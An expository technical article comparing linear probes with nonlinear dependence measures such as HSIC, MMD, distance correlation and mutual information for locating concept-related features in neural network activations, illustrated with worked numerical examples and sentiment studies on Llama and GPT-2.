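# Nonlinear dependence measures for finding concept-related features in neural networks

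## Concepts, internal features and what a linear probe can see

Nonlinear dependence measures are statistics that can detect any kind of relation between two variables, including relations that no straight line describes. Researchers can use them to look for parts of a neural network whose behaviour varies with some property of the input, such as whether a film review is favourable or whether a photograph contains a ruler. The most important measure here is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which compares similarities between data points in one variable with similarities in the other. The usual, simpler tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from a weighted sum of numbers inside the network. The argument for nonlinear measures is that they can detect relations that a weighted sum misses.

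### Activations, concepts and candidate features

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer then produces one vector of activations per token. A concept is a property of the input that people can label. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the name "concept-based interpretability" for work that starts from a labelled concept and looks for the parts of a network that correspond to it. With this approach, researchers find only concepts they already had in mind and could define well enough to label.

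A candidate feature is any part of the network that a researcher tests in this way. It may be a single neuron (one number), an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), a whole layer, or a direction (a fixed weighted combination of a layer's neurons). It may also be a sparse-autoencoder latent, which is one unit of a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few active components. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues note, which makes them a less natural choice than they may seem. Attention heads have the same problem.

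Sentiment in the Llama language models will serve as a running example. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) ran one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, each labelled positive or negative, through three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at every layer, at first only for the last token. The concept is the label, the candidate feature is the layer, and each data point pairs one activation vector with one label.

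### How a linear probe works

Write *a* for the activation vector. For a yes-or-no concept the commonest linear probe is logistic regression, which predicts the probability that the concept is present as

p(*a*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*a* + *b*))).

The probe learns only the weights *w* and the offset *b*. Training adjusts them to raise the probability of the correct labels on one set of examples, while the network stays frozen. The researcher then scores the probe on examples not used in training. Di Palma and colleagues trained probes on 6,920 reviews and tested them on 1,821. In the middle layers, logistic regression and linear support vector machines (another way of placing a flat boundary) both reached about 90% accuracy, as did a nonlinear support vector machine.

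Their best last-token result for the 8-billion-parameter model was 95.3%, from a linear probe at layer 14. This figure slightly overstates the probe's accuracy, because the probe was selected from many layers and twelve kinds of classifier by its accuracy on the test reviews. With a test set of this size, the standard error of an accuracy near 95% is about half a percentage point, so small differences between the leading probes mean little.

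Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to work in 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to image networks and gave it its name. They compared probes to thermometers that measure a model at many points without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the error of probes predicting the image's class fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

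Several things made the linear version standard. Fitting it is a convex problem, so there are no bad local solutions to get stuck in; Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use multi-layer probes partly because those lose this property. The fitted *w* is also a direction in activation space, which researchers can go on to remove or amplify. And a linear probe has less room to memorise. Belinkov describes an experiment by Hewitt and Liang in which each word received a random label, so that a probe could succeed only by learning the words by heart. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels than on the random ones, and for nonlinear probes the gap tended to be small. (The control suits properties of words. How to build one for a property of whole sentences, such as sentiment, is less clear.)

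Above all, linear probes have repeatedly worked. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) lists successful linear readouts and edits in language models and calls their effectiveness surprising, given how nonlinear the networks are.

### Two codes that a weighted sum misses

A neuron's activation might be near 0 for neutral sentences and near −2 or +2 for emotional ones, with half of the emotional sentences at each end. The activation clearly distinguishes the two kinds of sentence, but a linear probe on this neuron alone can't fully separate them, because its output can only rise or only fall as the activation increases. A cut-off between 0 and 2 misclassifies half of the emotional sentences. Logistic regression does worse because the two ends cancel, so the best-fitting weight is zero and every sentence gets the same probability.

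Real models contain something close to this. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small along which negative words gather at one end, positive words at the other and neutral words in between. For the label "positive or negative" that direction is an ideal linear feature. Relabel the same words "emotional or neutral" and it becomes a two-sided code. Linearity, then, is a property of the label and the activations together. (A probe with access to the whole layer might still find "emotional" along some other direction.)

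The other code needs two neurons. Suppose one is active when a sentence contains a negative word and the other when it contains a negation:

| Sentence | Negative word | Negation | Negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good | 0 | 0 | no |
| The film was bad | 1 | 0 | yes |
| The film was not good | 0 | 1 | yes |
| The film was not bad | 1 | 1 | no |

Negative sentiment is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two neurons, meaning it holds when exactly one of them is active. If the four sentences are drawn as the corners of a square, the two negative ones sit at opposite corners. No straight line separates them from the positive ones, a result that *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) credits to Minsky and Papert. A successful probe would need *w*₁ + *b* > 0 and *w*₂ + *b* > 0 for the negative sentences, and *b* ≤ 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b*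 ≤ 0 for the positive ones. Adding the first pair gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, but adding the second pair gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0.

If the four kinds of sentence are equally common, the negative-word neuron is active in half of the negative sentences and half of the positive ones, so on its own it carries no information about sentiment. The same is true of the negation neuron. A researcher who tests neurons one at a time will therefore miss the concept with any measure, however flexible, and has to test the two neurons together as one candidate feature to find it.

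It is less certain how much this should worry anyone who probes a whole layer, because networks can combine features themselves. Tigges and colleagues looked at 27 examples of negation, such as the word "doubt" in "Don't doubt it", and found that the sentiment reading at the negated word usually changed sign between the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small. A linear readout that fails in an early layer can succeed in a later one, after the network has combined the features. Marks also observed in 2024 that directions for the XOR of two features are common in trained models, and *Compressed Computation* (2025) takes up this observation. In that paper's toy network, the XOR direction required much larger weights than the direction for a single input, so a probe with a penalty on large weights would tend to favour the single input.

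### Zero correlation is weaker than independence

What the two codes share is zero correlation between each activation and the label. The covariance of an activation *A* and a label *Y* is E[*AY*] − E[*A*]E[*Y*], where E stands for the average, and correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations. When *Y* is 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent", and a share *p* of inputs has the concept, the covariance works out as

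Cov(*A*, *Y*) = *p*(1 − *p*) × (mean of *A* when present − mean of *A* when absent).

So correlation with a yes-or-no concept compares two averages and nothing else.

Independence is a much stronger condition than zero correlation. *A* and *Y* are independent if, for every set *S* of activation values and every label *y*, the probability that *A* falls in *S* and *Y* equals *y* is the product of the two separate probabilities. For a yes-or-no concept, this means that the whole distribution of activations, including its average, spread and shape, is the same with and without the concept. Independence implies zero correlation (provided the variances are finite), but the converse is false, as the number line example shows. Activations there average 0 for both emotional and neutral sentences, but their variance is 4 for emotional sentences and close to 0 for neutral ones. Squaring the activation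 makes it almost perfectly correlated with the label.

Two variables are independent exactly when *f*(*A*) and *g*(*Y*) are uncorrelated for every pair of bounded functions *f* and *g*. A linear probe is limited to linear *f*, while kernel measures such as HSIC cover a very large family of functions at once.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give a formula that ties covariance to what a probe learns. They study probes that predict a number by least squares. Along each principal direction of the activations (the axes that make the coordinates uncorrelated with one another), the fitted weight is

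*w* = cov / (σ² + λ/*n*),

where cov is the covariance with the target, σ² the variance along that direction, *n* the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty on large weights. A direction whose covariance is zero gets no weight, however strongly it depends on the target in some other way. In a finite sample, though, chance makes the covariance slightly different from zero. Without a penalty, the formula divides that small error by σ², and the weight on a quiet, irrelevant direction can become very large. A linear probe can therefore overlook a real dependence and, on the same data, put most of its weight on noise.

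### Dependent, readable, used

Papers often conflate three claims that require different evidence: that a layer's activations depend on a concept, that a simple predictor can predict the concept from those activations, and that the network uses the concept.

Dependence is the weakest condition, requiring only that the distribution of activations change with the concept. A layer that retains much of its input will depend at least slightly on almost any visible property of that input. Processing cannot add information about the label, so the raw pixels of a photograph are at least as informative about its contents as any later layer. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a dump of the image file as code. The code contains more information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape. Dependence also does not require a trained network. In their experiments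 on handwritten digits, passing the input through the random layers of an untrained network reduced a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

A concept is readable if a specified kind of predictor beats a sensible baseline on held-out data. Readability implies dependence, but it is relative to the predictor and the dataset, and the predictor may be relying on a correlate of the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that picks up word frequency instead. Readability is also a poor guide to what the model will do. When Di Palma and colleagues asked the smallest Llama for the sentiment of a review, it was right 72% of the time, while a probe on its tenth layer was right 94.5% of the time. The wording of the prompt may explain some of the gap, but the layer held more information about sentiment than the model's answers showed.

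To show that a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. When Tigges and colleagues removed their sentiment direction, classification of the Stanford reviews lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. But a direction that predicts a concept well does not always affect the output. Emneby and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people, then replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another's to see whether the predicted decade followed. The probe without a penalty had the lowest prediction error, but swapping along its direction had no more effect than leaving the model alone. A penalised probe with a worse prediction error roughly halved the mean squared gap between the model's answer and the intended decade, from 13.7 to 7.1. They fitted and scored the probes on the same 8,000 prompts, so overfitting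 explains part of the first probe's good score. However, they found the same mismatch between prediction error and effect on the output in a small network where they could list every possible input and so had no sampling noise.

Linear probes can also do poorly on activations that affect a model's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count squares and rectangles. In the final layers, linear probes on the patches that contained objects recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting those patches between images did not change the model's count. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, yet transplanting a patch could switch the count. The study tested one model on synthetic images and used only linear probes. The middle layers may hold the count in a form that linear probes miss, or they may hold only a rough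 trace of it. Huang and Chang favour the second explanation because, in images with more objects, transplants moved the count towards the right number but did not reliably reach it. A measure of nonlinear dependence would help to distinguish these explanations, but, like a probe, it could not replace transplants as a test of whether the patches affect the model's count.

### Measuring without a trained predictor

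A nonlinear probe can detect nonlinear codes, but its score depends on the probe as well as the network. A more flexible probe can memorise labels or compute a concept that the network never computed. For example, a small neural network given the two neurons in the table above will learn to compute their XOR. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) checks for this by subtracting each probe's accuracy on random labels from its accuracy on the real ones, then comparing the linear and nonlinear results. Such comparisons still depend on the probe's architecture, penalty and training run. Belinkov recommends probes without trainable parameters where possible, because they avoid some of these problems.

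A dependence measure is a single number computed from the pairs of activations and labels, with no weights to fit. The researcher can compare it with the values obtained after shuffling the labels. The researcher still has to make choices, above all how to measure similarity between two activation vectors. A flexible measure also has the XOR problem, since it will detect a relation between the pair of neurons and sentiment whether or not any later layer combines them.

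A researcher who uses a dependence score instead of a linear probe gives up a lot. The score contains no *w*, so there is no direction to remove, amplify or compare with another model's. It also makes no prediction for a new review, and its size is harder to interpret than "right 95 times in 100". Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, used a direction to study sentiment in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. They compared positive and negative versions of the same event, found a stable shared direction and subtracted it. It accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of a typical difference between the two versions, and part of the remainder varied with tone and intended audience. This does not show that the models encode sentiment nonlinearly, but a single dependence score for the whole layer would not have separated the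 shared direction from the remainder.

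## Theory: how a kernel dependence measure is computed and what it guarantees

HSIC compares inputs in pairs. If a layer's activations depend on a concept, the similarity between two inputs' activations should be related to the similarity between their labels. A researcher therefore computes both similarities for every pair and checks whether they rise and fall together across pairs.

### From similarities to a score

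A smaller version of the two-sided "emotional" neuron illustrates each step. Four sentences produce activations of −1, 0, 0 and 1. Their labels are 1, 0, 0 and 1, where 1 means emotional. The correlation between activation and label is zero.

The researcher first chooses a kernel, the function that scores similarity. The usual choice for activations is the Gaussian kernel,

k(*a*, *a*′) = exp(−‖*a* − *a*′‖² / 2σ²),

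where ‖*a* − *a*′‖ is the distance between two activation vectors and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With σ = 1, identical activations score 1, activations one unit apart score 0.607 and activations two units apart score 0.135. These values fill the matrix *K*:

| | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−1** | 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.135 |
| **0** | 0.607 | 1 | 1 | 0.607 |
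| **0** | 0.607 | 1 | 1 | 0.607 |
| **1** | 0.135 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1 |

A second matrix, *L*, holds the similarities between labels. For 0/1 labels the simplest kernel is the product *yy*′, which is 1 when both sentences are emotional and 0 otherwise.

Both matrices need centring, because two matrices of mostly positive numbers would look related even if their patterns were unrelated. Centring subtracts the row and column averages from each entry, then adds back the average of the whole matrix. In matrix form this is *HKH*, where *H* = *I* − (1/*n*)**11**ᵀ, *I* is the identity matrix, *n* is the number of data points and **11**ᵀ is a matrix of ones. In the example, the centred label similarity is +0.25 for two sentences with the same label and −0.25 for two with different labels.

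The last step multiplies the two centred matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum equals tr(*KHLH*), where tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal, and the standard estimate is

HSIC = tr(*KHLH*) / (*n* − 1)².

For the four sentences, the trace is 0.355 and the estimate is 0.355/9 = 0.039. Some papers, including *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2024), divide by *n*² instead, which gives 0.355/16 = 0.022. The difference vanishes as *n* grows. The calculations below divide by *n*² because that gives the exact value when the data points are the whole distribution.

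Neither version can be negative, and both tend to come out above zero even when activations and labels are independent. Song, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, removed this bias. They set the diagonals of *K* and *L* to zero, since a point's similarity to itself carries no information about dependence, and computed

[tr(*KL*) + (**1**ᵀ*K***1**)(**1**ᵀ*L***1**) / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀ*KL***1**) / (*n* − 2)] / (*n*(*n* − 3)),

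where **1**ᵀ*K***1** is the sum of all entries of *K*. If the four sentences are a sample rather than the whole distribution, this estimate is −0.013. The true HSIC is never negative, so a negative estimate means that the sample contains no sign of dependence.

All of these estimates require the similarity between every pair of samples. For the 6,920 training reviews that Di Palma and colleagues used, *K* would have about 48 million entries, which is manageable on a laptop. For a million tokens, it would have a trillion entries.

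### Normalising the score

Raw HSIC has no natural upper limit, since doubling a kernel doubles the score. The normalised version divides by the sizes of the two centred matrices:

nHSIC = tr(*KHLH*) / (‖*HKH*‖ ‖*HLH*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Researchers also call this quantity centred kernel alignment. It lies between 0 and 1, and for the four sentences it is 0.38. With a linear kernel on a single neuron's activation and on the label, it reduces to the square of the ordinary correlation. An older relative, kernel target alignment, skips the centring; Song and colleagues note that in practice people often drop its denominator too.

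### The permutation test

A score of 0.022 means little until the researcher knows what scores chance alone would produce. The permutation test supplies that comparison:

1. Compute HSIC for the real pairs of activations and labels.
2. Shuffle the labels at random, so that each activation gets the label of an arbitrary input, and recompute the score.
3. Repeat the shuffle *B* times and count the number *b* of shuffled scores that equal or exceed the real one.
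4. Report the p-value, (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1).

The added ones count the real pairing as one of the possible shuffles. As Xu and colleagues explain, this keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below the chosen level for any sample size. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Shuffling rearranges only *L*, so the researcher can centre *K* once and reuse it.

Four sentences are far too few for this test. There are six ways to label two of them "emotional". The real labelling scores 0.022, the reverse labelling (with the two zeros as emotional) scores the same, and the other four score 0.027. Every labelling scores at least as high as the real one, so the p-value is 1. With 25 copies of each sentence, the real score is still 0.022, but shuffled labels now average about 0.0008, so the dependence is clear.

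Shuffling is necessary because scores that arise by chance follow no single standard distribution. Xu and colleagues show that, under independence, *n* times the unbiased estimate approaches a mixture of shifted chi-squared variables whose shape depends on the kernels and the data. Chance scores therefore shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, but a real dependence keeps the estimate close to a fixed positive number, so the test detects it with enough data.

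The test assumes that shuffled data are as likely as the real data when there is no dependence. Tokens from the same review violate this assumption because they share a label and have related activations. Shuffling token by token would treat a hundred tokens from one review as a hundred independent pieces of evidence. If the label belongs to the review, the researcher can avoid this by keeping one activation vector per review or by shuffling the labels of whole reviews. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) covers the related problem of weakly dependent observations.

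### What the score adds up

Every kernel k has a function φ that turns an activation into a vector of features, possibly an infinitely long one, such that k(*a*, *a*′) is the inner product of φ(*a*) and φ(*a*′). For one neuron, the quadratic kernel (1 + *aa*′)² has the features 1, √2·*a* and *a*². The linear kernel *a*·*a*′ has only the activations themselves as features. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, but the calculation doesn't require writing them out because it uses only the similarities k(*a*, *a*′).

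Labels have their own features, ψ(*y*). The cross-covariance operator is a table with one row for each activation feature and one column for each label feature. Each cell holds the covariance between its row's feature and its column's feature. HSIC is the sum of the squared cells, and "Hilbert-Schmidt" refers to this way of measuring the size of an infinite table. The table also determines Cov(*f*(*A*), *g*(*Y*)) for any function *f* built from the activation features and any function *g* built from the label features, so if all its cells are zero, no such pair of functions is correlated.

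Written with similarities instead of features, the same sum is

HSIC = E[k(*A*, *A*′) l(*Y*, *Y*′)] + E[k(*A*, *A*′)] E[l(*Y*, *Y*′)] − 2 E[k(*A*, *A*′) l(*Y*, *Y*″)],

where l is the label kernel and (*A*, *A*′, *A*″) and (*Y*, *Y*′, *Y*″) come from three inputs drawn independently. The first term uses pairs of inputs as they are, and the other two correct for what the similarities would give without any relation.

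### When zero means independence

HSIC is zero whenever the two variables are independent, but whether a zero HSIC implies independence depends on the kernels. It does if both kernels are *characteristic*, meaning that two different distributions never have the same average feature vector. The linear kernel is not characteristic, because its average feature vector is the mean, and many distributions share a mean. The quadratic kernel's average feature vector determines only the mean and variance, which is enough for the four sentences, whose classes differ in variance. Gaussian kernels are characteristic for any bandwidth, and so is the kernel behind distance correlation, described below.

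Song and colleagues, citing earlier work, required universal kernels to guarantee that HSIC is zero only when the two variables are independent. The functions of a universal kernel can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* (Gretton, 2015) showed that a weaker condition is enough for the same guarantee, namely that the kernel on each variable is characteristic.

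This result is specific to two variables. With three or more, kernels that are only characteristic can miss a joint dependence, as Szabó and Sriperumbudur (2017) showed in *Characteristic and Universal Tensor Product Kernels*. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (2026) gives a form of universality as a sufficient condition for detecting any joint dependence. This would matter for a test of joint independence between an activation, a concept and a possible confound. It doesn't affect a test of fifty neurons against one concept, because the fifty activations form a single vector and so count as one variable.

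The label kernel must also be characteristic. The product *yy*′ is characteristic on 0/1 labels, because the average label determines the whole distribution, but it is not characteristic on three labels coded 0, 1 and 2. Suppose these codes stand for negative, neutral and positive reviews, all equally common, and a neuron is active only for neutral ones. The neuron's covariance with the code is zero, and the product kernel gives an HSIC of zero whatever kernel is used for the activations. Giving each category its own 0/1 column and summing the products across columns produces a characteristic kernel.

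These guarantees concern the true distribution. For finite samples, Song and colleagues proved that if both kernels take values between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ their estimate is within 8√(log(2/δ)/*n*) of the true HSIC. With 6,920 reviews and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.18. But for a yes-or-no concept with the product kernel on the labels, HSIC can't exceed 0.125 under these conditions, so this margin doesn't rule out any possible value. A margin of 0.01 would require about 2.4 million reviews. The bound is very cautious because it holds for every possible distribution, but it gives no reason to trust a small positive score without a permutation test.

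The theory also doesn't guarantee that a dependence can be detected with a realistic amount of data. Xu and colleagues give an extreme example in which two random numbers are independent except that the fifteenth decimal place of one is copied into the other. A Gaussian kernel would eventually detect this dependence, but only with an impractically large number of samples. The number of samples needed for ordinary dependences depends on bandwidth and dimension, and simulations are the best way to estimate it.

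### A yes-or-no concept

For a concept that is either present or absent, HSIC has a much simpler form. Let *p* be the prevalence, meaning the share of inputs with the concept, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average feature vectors φ(*A*) for inputs with and without it. Then

Cov(φ(*A*), *Y*) = E[φ(*A*)*Y*] − E[φ(*A*)] E[*Y*]
= *p*μ₁ − *p*(*p*μ₁ + (1 − *p*)μ₀)
= *p*(1 − *p*)(μ₁ − μ₀).

This is the earlier formula for the covariance of a single activation with a label, except that feature vectors have replaced activations. With the product kernel on the labels, HSIC is the squared length of this vector:

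HSIC = *p*²(1 − *p*)² × MMD², where MMD² = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖².

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance between two distributions, here the activations with and without the concept. In terms of similarities, its square is the average similarity of two inputs that both have the concept, plus the average similarity of two that both lack it, minus twice the average similarity of one input from each group. For the four sentences, still treated as the whole distribution,

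MMD² = (1 + 0.135)/2 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 ≈ 0.355.

Here *p* = 1/2, so HSIC is 0.355/16 = 0.022, as before. Some papers define the Gaussian kernel without the 2 in front of σ². With that definition, "bandwidth 1" gives 0.773 instead of 0.355, so scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same definition.

The same calculation applies to the XOR code from the negation example, provided the researcher tests its two neurons together. Two sentences with the same sentiment are either identical or √2 apart, and two with opposite sentiments are always 1 apart. With bandwidth 1, MMD² is about 0.155. The linear kernel still gives zero for the pair, because both classes have their mean at the centre of the square.

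MMD also gives back a little of what a researcher loses by giving up a probe's weights. It equals the largest difference between the two classes in the average of any function *f* built from the kernel's features, provided *f* has size at most 1. The function that achieves this maximum is proportional to

*f*(*a*) = (average similarity of *a* to inputs with the concept) − (average similarity of *a* to inputs without it).

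For the four sentences, *f* is −0.04 at the two ends and −0.39 in the middle, so a plot of *f* would show that both extremes correspond to emotional sentences. In a layer with thousands of neurons, *f* can't be plotted this way, but it still assigns a number to every new input.

### Rare concepts score low

The factor *p*²(1 − *p*)² makes raw HSIC very sensitive to prevalence. This factor is 1/16 for a balanced concept and about 0.000098 for a concept present in 1% of inputs, so with the same separation between the classes, the rare concept scores about 640 times lower. Ranking concepts by raw HSIC would therefore partly rank them by prevalence.

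Normalising removes only one of the two factors of *p*(1 − *p*), because it divides by the size of the centred label matrix, which is *np*(1 − *p*). If the overall spread of the activations is the same, the rare concept still scores about 25 times lower. Song and colleagues describe a scaling that removes both factors. They replace the labels with 1/*n*₁ for inputs that have the concept and −1/*n*₀ for those that don't, where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the class sizes. The trace then equals the squared MMD of the sample.

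For two-valued labels, the choice of label kernel l only multiplies the product-kernel score by the constant l(1, 1) + l(0, 0) − 2l(0, 1). Neither this constant nor the prevalence factor affects the permutation test, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the number of positives. Rescaling the score can't make up for a shortage of positive examples, however. For a concept with 1% prevalence, μ₁ is estimated from only ten of 1,000 inputs.

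### The linear kernel and the linear probe

If the activation kernel is linear, the average feature vectors are the ordinary class means *m*₁ and *m*₀, and

linear HSIC = *p*²(1 − *p*)² ‖*m*₁ − *m*₀‖².

It is zero exactly when the two means are equal. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that the means are equal exactly when no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess under any convex loss. They call this condition linear guardedness and base their method for erasing concepts from activations on it. Convex losses include the logistic loss, squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines, so the theorem covers the usual ways of training a linear probe.

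If two classes have the same mean, a linear probe trained with a convex loss can do no better than a constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction, which for a linear predictor is its prediction at the class mean. Since the classes share that mean, giving this one prediction for every input does at least as well as the probe. If the means differ, logistic regression can improve on the best constant guess, which assigns probability *p* to every input. At that guess, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −Cov(*A*, *Y*). This is nonzero when the means differ, so a small step along the covariance lowers the loss.

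"Better" here means a lower loss, not higher accuracy. The linear rule "emotional if the activation exceeds 0.5" gets three of the four sentences right, while a constant guess gets two. Logistic regression does not arrive at this rule because its loss heavily penalises confident errors, and the rule would make one on the sentence at −1. With the hinge loss, the rule can tie with the constant guess, and only the usual penalty on large weights breaks the tie in favour of the constant guess.

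He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that measures based on ranking have a similar loophole. The paper uses the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose four positive inputs have activations −3, 1, 1 and 1, and all negative inputs have 0. Both means are zero, but the positive input has the higher activation in three pairs out of four, so ranking by activation gives an AUROC of 0.75. A logistic probe fitted to these data would output a constant and reach an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Linear HSIC is thus zero exactly when trained linear probes do no better than chance, but a linear rule picked by hand can sometimes do better even then.

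HSIC also doesn't measure how well a probe would do. Linear HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances, cov², between the label and the activations along their principal directions. The share of the label's variance that an unpenalised least-squares probe explains is proportional to the sum of cov²/σ², where σ² is here the variance along each direction. Linear HSIC lacks this division, so it doesn't correct for noise. For a balanced concept, suppose one neuron's class means are 0.1 apart and its standard deviation within each class is 0.01, so the classes barely overlap. A second neuron's means are 1 apart and its standard deviation within each class is 10, so a probe on it would be right about 52% of the time if the activations are normally distributed. Linear HSIC is 100 times higher for the second neuron. Scaling each neuron to unit variance first would reverse the order.

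The argument from Jensen's inequality applies to kernel features φ(*a*) as well as to activations. If HSIC with a given kernel is zero, no predictor that is linear in φ(*a*) beats a constant guess under a convex loss. For the Gaussian kernel, these predictors include kernel support vector machines and kernel logistic regression. In this sense, choosing between linear and Gaussian HSIC amounts to choosing between families of probes, without having to train any of them.

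### Distance correlation

Distance correlation does the same job with distances in place of similarities. Its numerator, the squared distance covariance, is

dCov²(*A*, *Y*) = E[‖*A* − *A*′‖ ‖*Y* − *Y*′‖] + E‖*A* − *A*′‖ E‖*Y* − *Y*′‖ − 2 E[‖*A* − *A*′‖ ‖*Y* − *Y*″‖],

and the squared distance correlation is

dCor² = dCov²(*A*, *Y*) / √(dCov²(*A*, *A*) dCov²(*Y*, *Y*)).

The first formula has the same three terms as HSIC. Statisticians developed distance covariance separately from the kernel methods of machine learning, and Sejdinovic and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, showed that the two approaches are equivalent. The kernel that connects them is

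k(*a*, *a*′) = ½(‖*a*‖ + ‖*a*′‖ − ‖*a* − *a*′‖),

which *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* lists among the characteristic kernels. Centring removes the first two terms and leaves −½ times the distance. With this kernel on both variables, dCov² is exactly four times HSIC, and squared distance correlation is the normalised HSIC. On 0/1 labels the distance kernel is simply the product *yy*′.

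For the four sentences, the squared distance covariance is 0.125 and the distance correlation is 0.67, while the ordinary correlation is zero. The distance measures have no bandwidth to choose, which makes them simpler to use but harder to adapt to the data.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how far the joint distribution of activations and labels is from the distribution they would have if they were independent. For discrete values,

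I(*A*; *Y*) = Σ P(*a*, *y*) log₂ [P(*a*, *y*) / (P(*a*) P(*y*))],

in bits. Equivalently, it is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label once the activation is known. In the example the activation settles the label completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the full uncertainty of a balanced yes-or-no label.

Bits have a meaning that HSIC scores lack, and a probe's results translate into them. An inequality due to Fano limits how uncertain a label can remain when some predictor guesses it with a given error rate. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, the 95.3% accuracy that Di Palma and colleagues reached at layer 14 implies at least 0.73 bits of information about sentiment, out of a possible 1. (This treats the accuracy on the test reviews as the true accuracy.)

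The drawback of mutual information is that it is hard to estimate. Direct methods need the probability density of the activations, which is practically impossible to estimate well in thousands of dimensions. Unlike HSIC, newer methods require training a predictor. They train a neural network to tell real pairs of activations and labels from shuffled ones, and derive a lower bound on the mutual information from how well it does so.

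HSIC and mutual information both compare the joint distribution with the independent one, but they use different distances. HSIC is the squared MMD between the two. Xu and colleagues used this common form to derive an inequality. If k(*a*, *a*) l(*y*, *y*) never exceeds ν², then

HSIC / (2ν²) ≤ I(*A*; *Y*),

with mutual information in natural units (1 bit is 0.69 of them). They first bound HSIC by the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, and then bound this difference by the mutual information. A positive HSIC therefore guarantees some positive amount of information. As an estimate of the amount, the inequality can be useless: for the four sentences it guarantees 0.016 bits, when the true value is 1.

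### Agreement at zero, disagreement in size

With characteristic kernels, HSIC and mutual information are zero in exactly the same cases. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves with a counterexample that when both are positive, neither value determines the other.

No formula can convert HSIC into mutual information, or the reverse. The proof starts with two pairs of dependent variables, (*X*₁, *Z*₁) and (*X*₂, *Z*₂), that have different mutual information. For example, two jointly normal pairs with correlations 0.5 and 0.9 have 0.21 and 1.20 bits. Multiplying *Z* by a number *c* between 0 and 1 doesn't change the mutual information, because anyone who knows *cZ* can recover *Z* by dividing by *c*. But as *c* approaches 0, the values of *cZ* crowd together, the Gaussian kernel scores any two of them as almost identical, and HSIC falls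 continuously towards 0. One can therefore pick a small target HSIC and shrink each *Z* until its pair has exactly that value. The two pairs then have equal HSIC but different mutual information. Shrinking only *Z*₂ far enough gives the 1.20-bit pair a lower HSIC than the 0.21-bit pair.

The same thing happens to the four sentences when every activation becomes ten times smaller:

| Measure | Activations −1, 0, 0, 1 | Activations −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 |
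|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0 | 0 |
| HSIC (Gaussian, σ = 1) | 0.022 | 0.000005 |
| Normalised HSIC (same kernel) | 0.38 | 0.004 |
| Distance correlation | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Normalisation doesn't fix the Gaussian score, because a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is far larger than the data behaves almost like a linear one, and the linear score here is zero. Setting the bandwidth in proportion to the typical distance between data points would cancel a uniform change of scale, and distance correlation does so automatically. Uneven changes can still alter both scores. If only the positive activations are stretched, so that the activations become −1, 0, 0 and 3, the distance correlation drops from 0.67 to 0.64, although the activation still determines the label. Simai and colleagues accept that suitable normalisation, or regularisation that evens out the features,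 can reduce the mismatch, but it makes maximising HSIC equivalent to maximising information only under additional assumptions.

When they train a network to erase a concept, they therefore remove the concept by pushing HSIC towards zero, where the two measures agree. To preserve everything else, they require a decoder to reconstruct the original activations instead of maximising HSIC.

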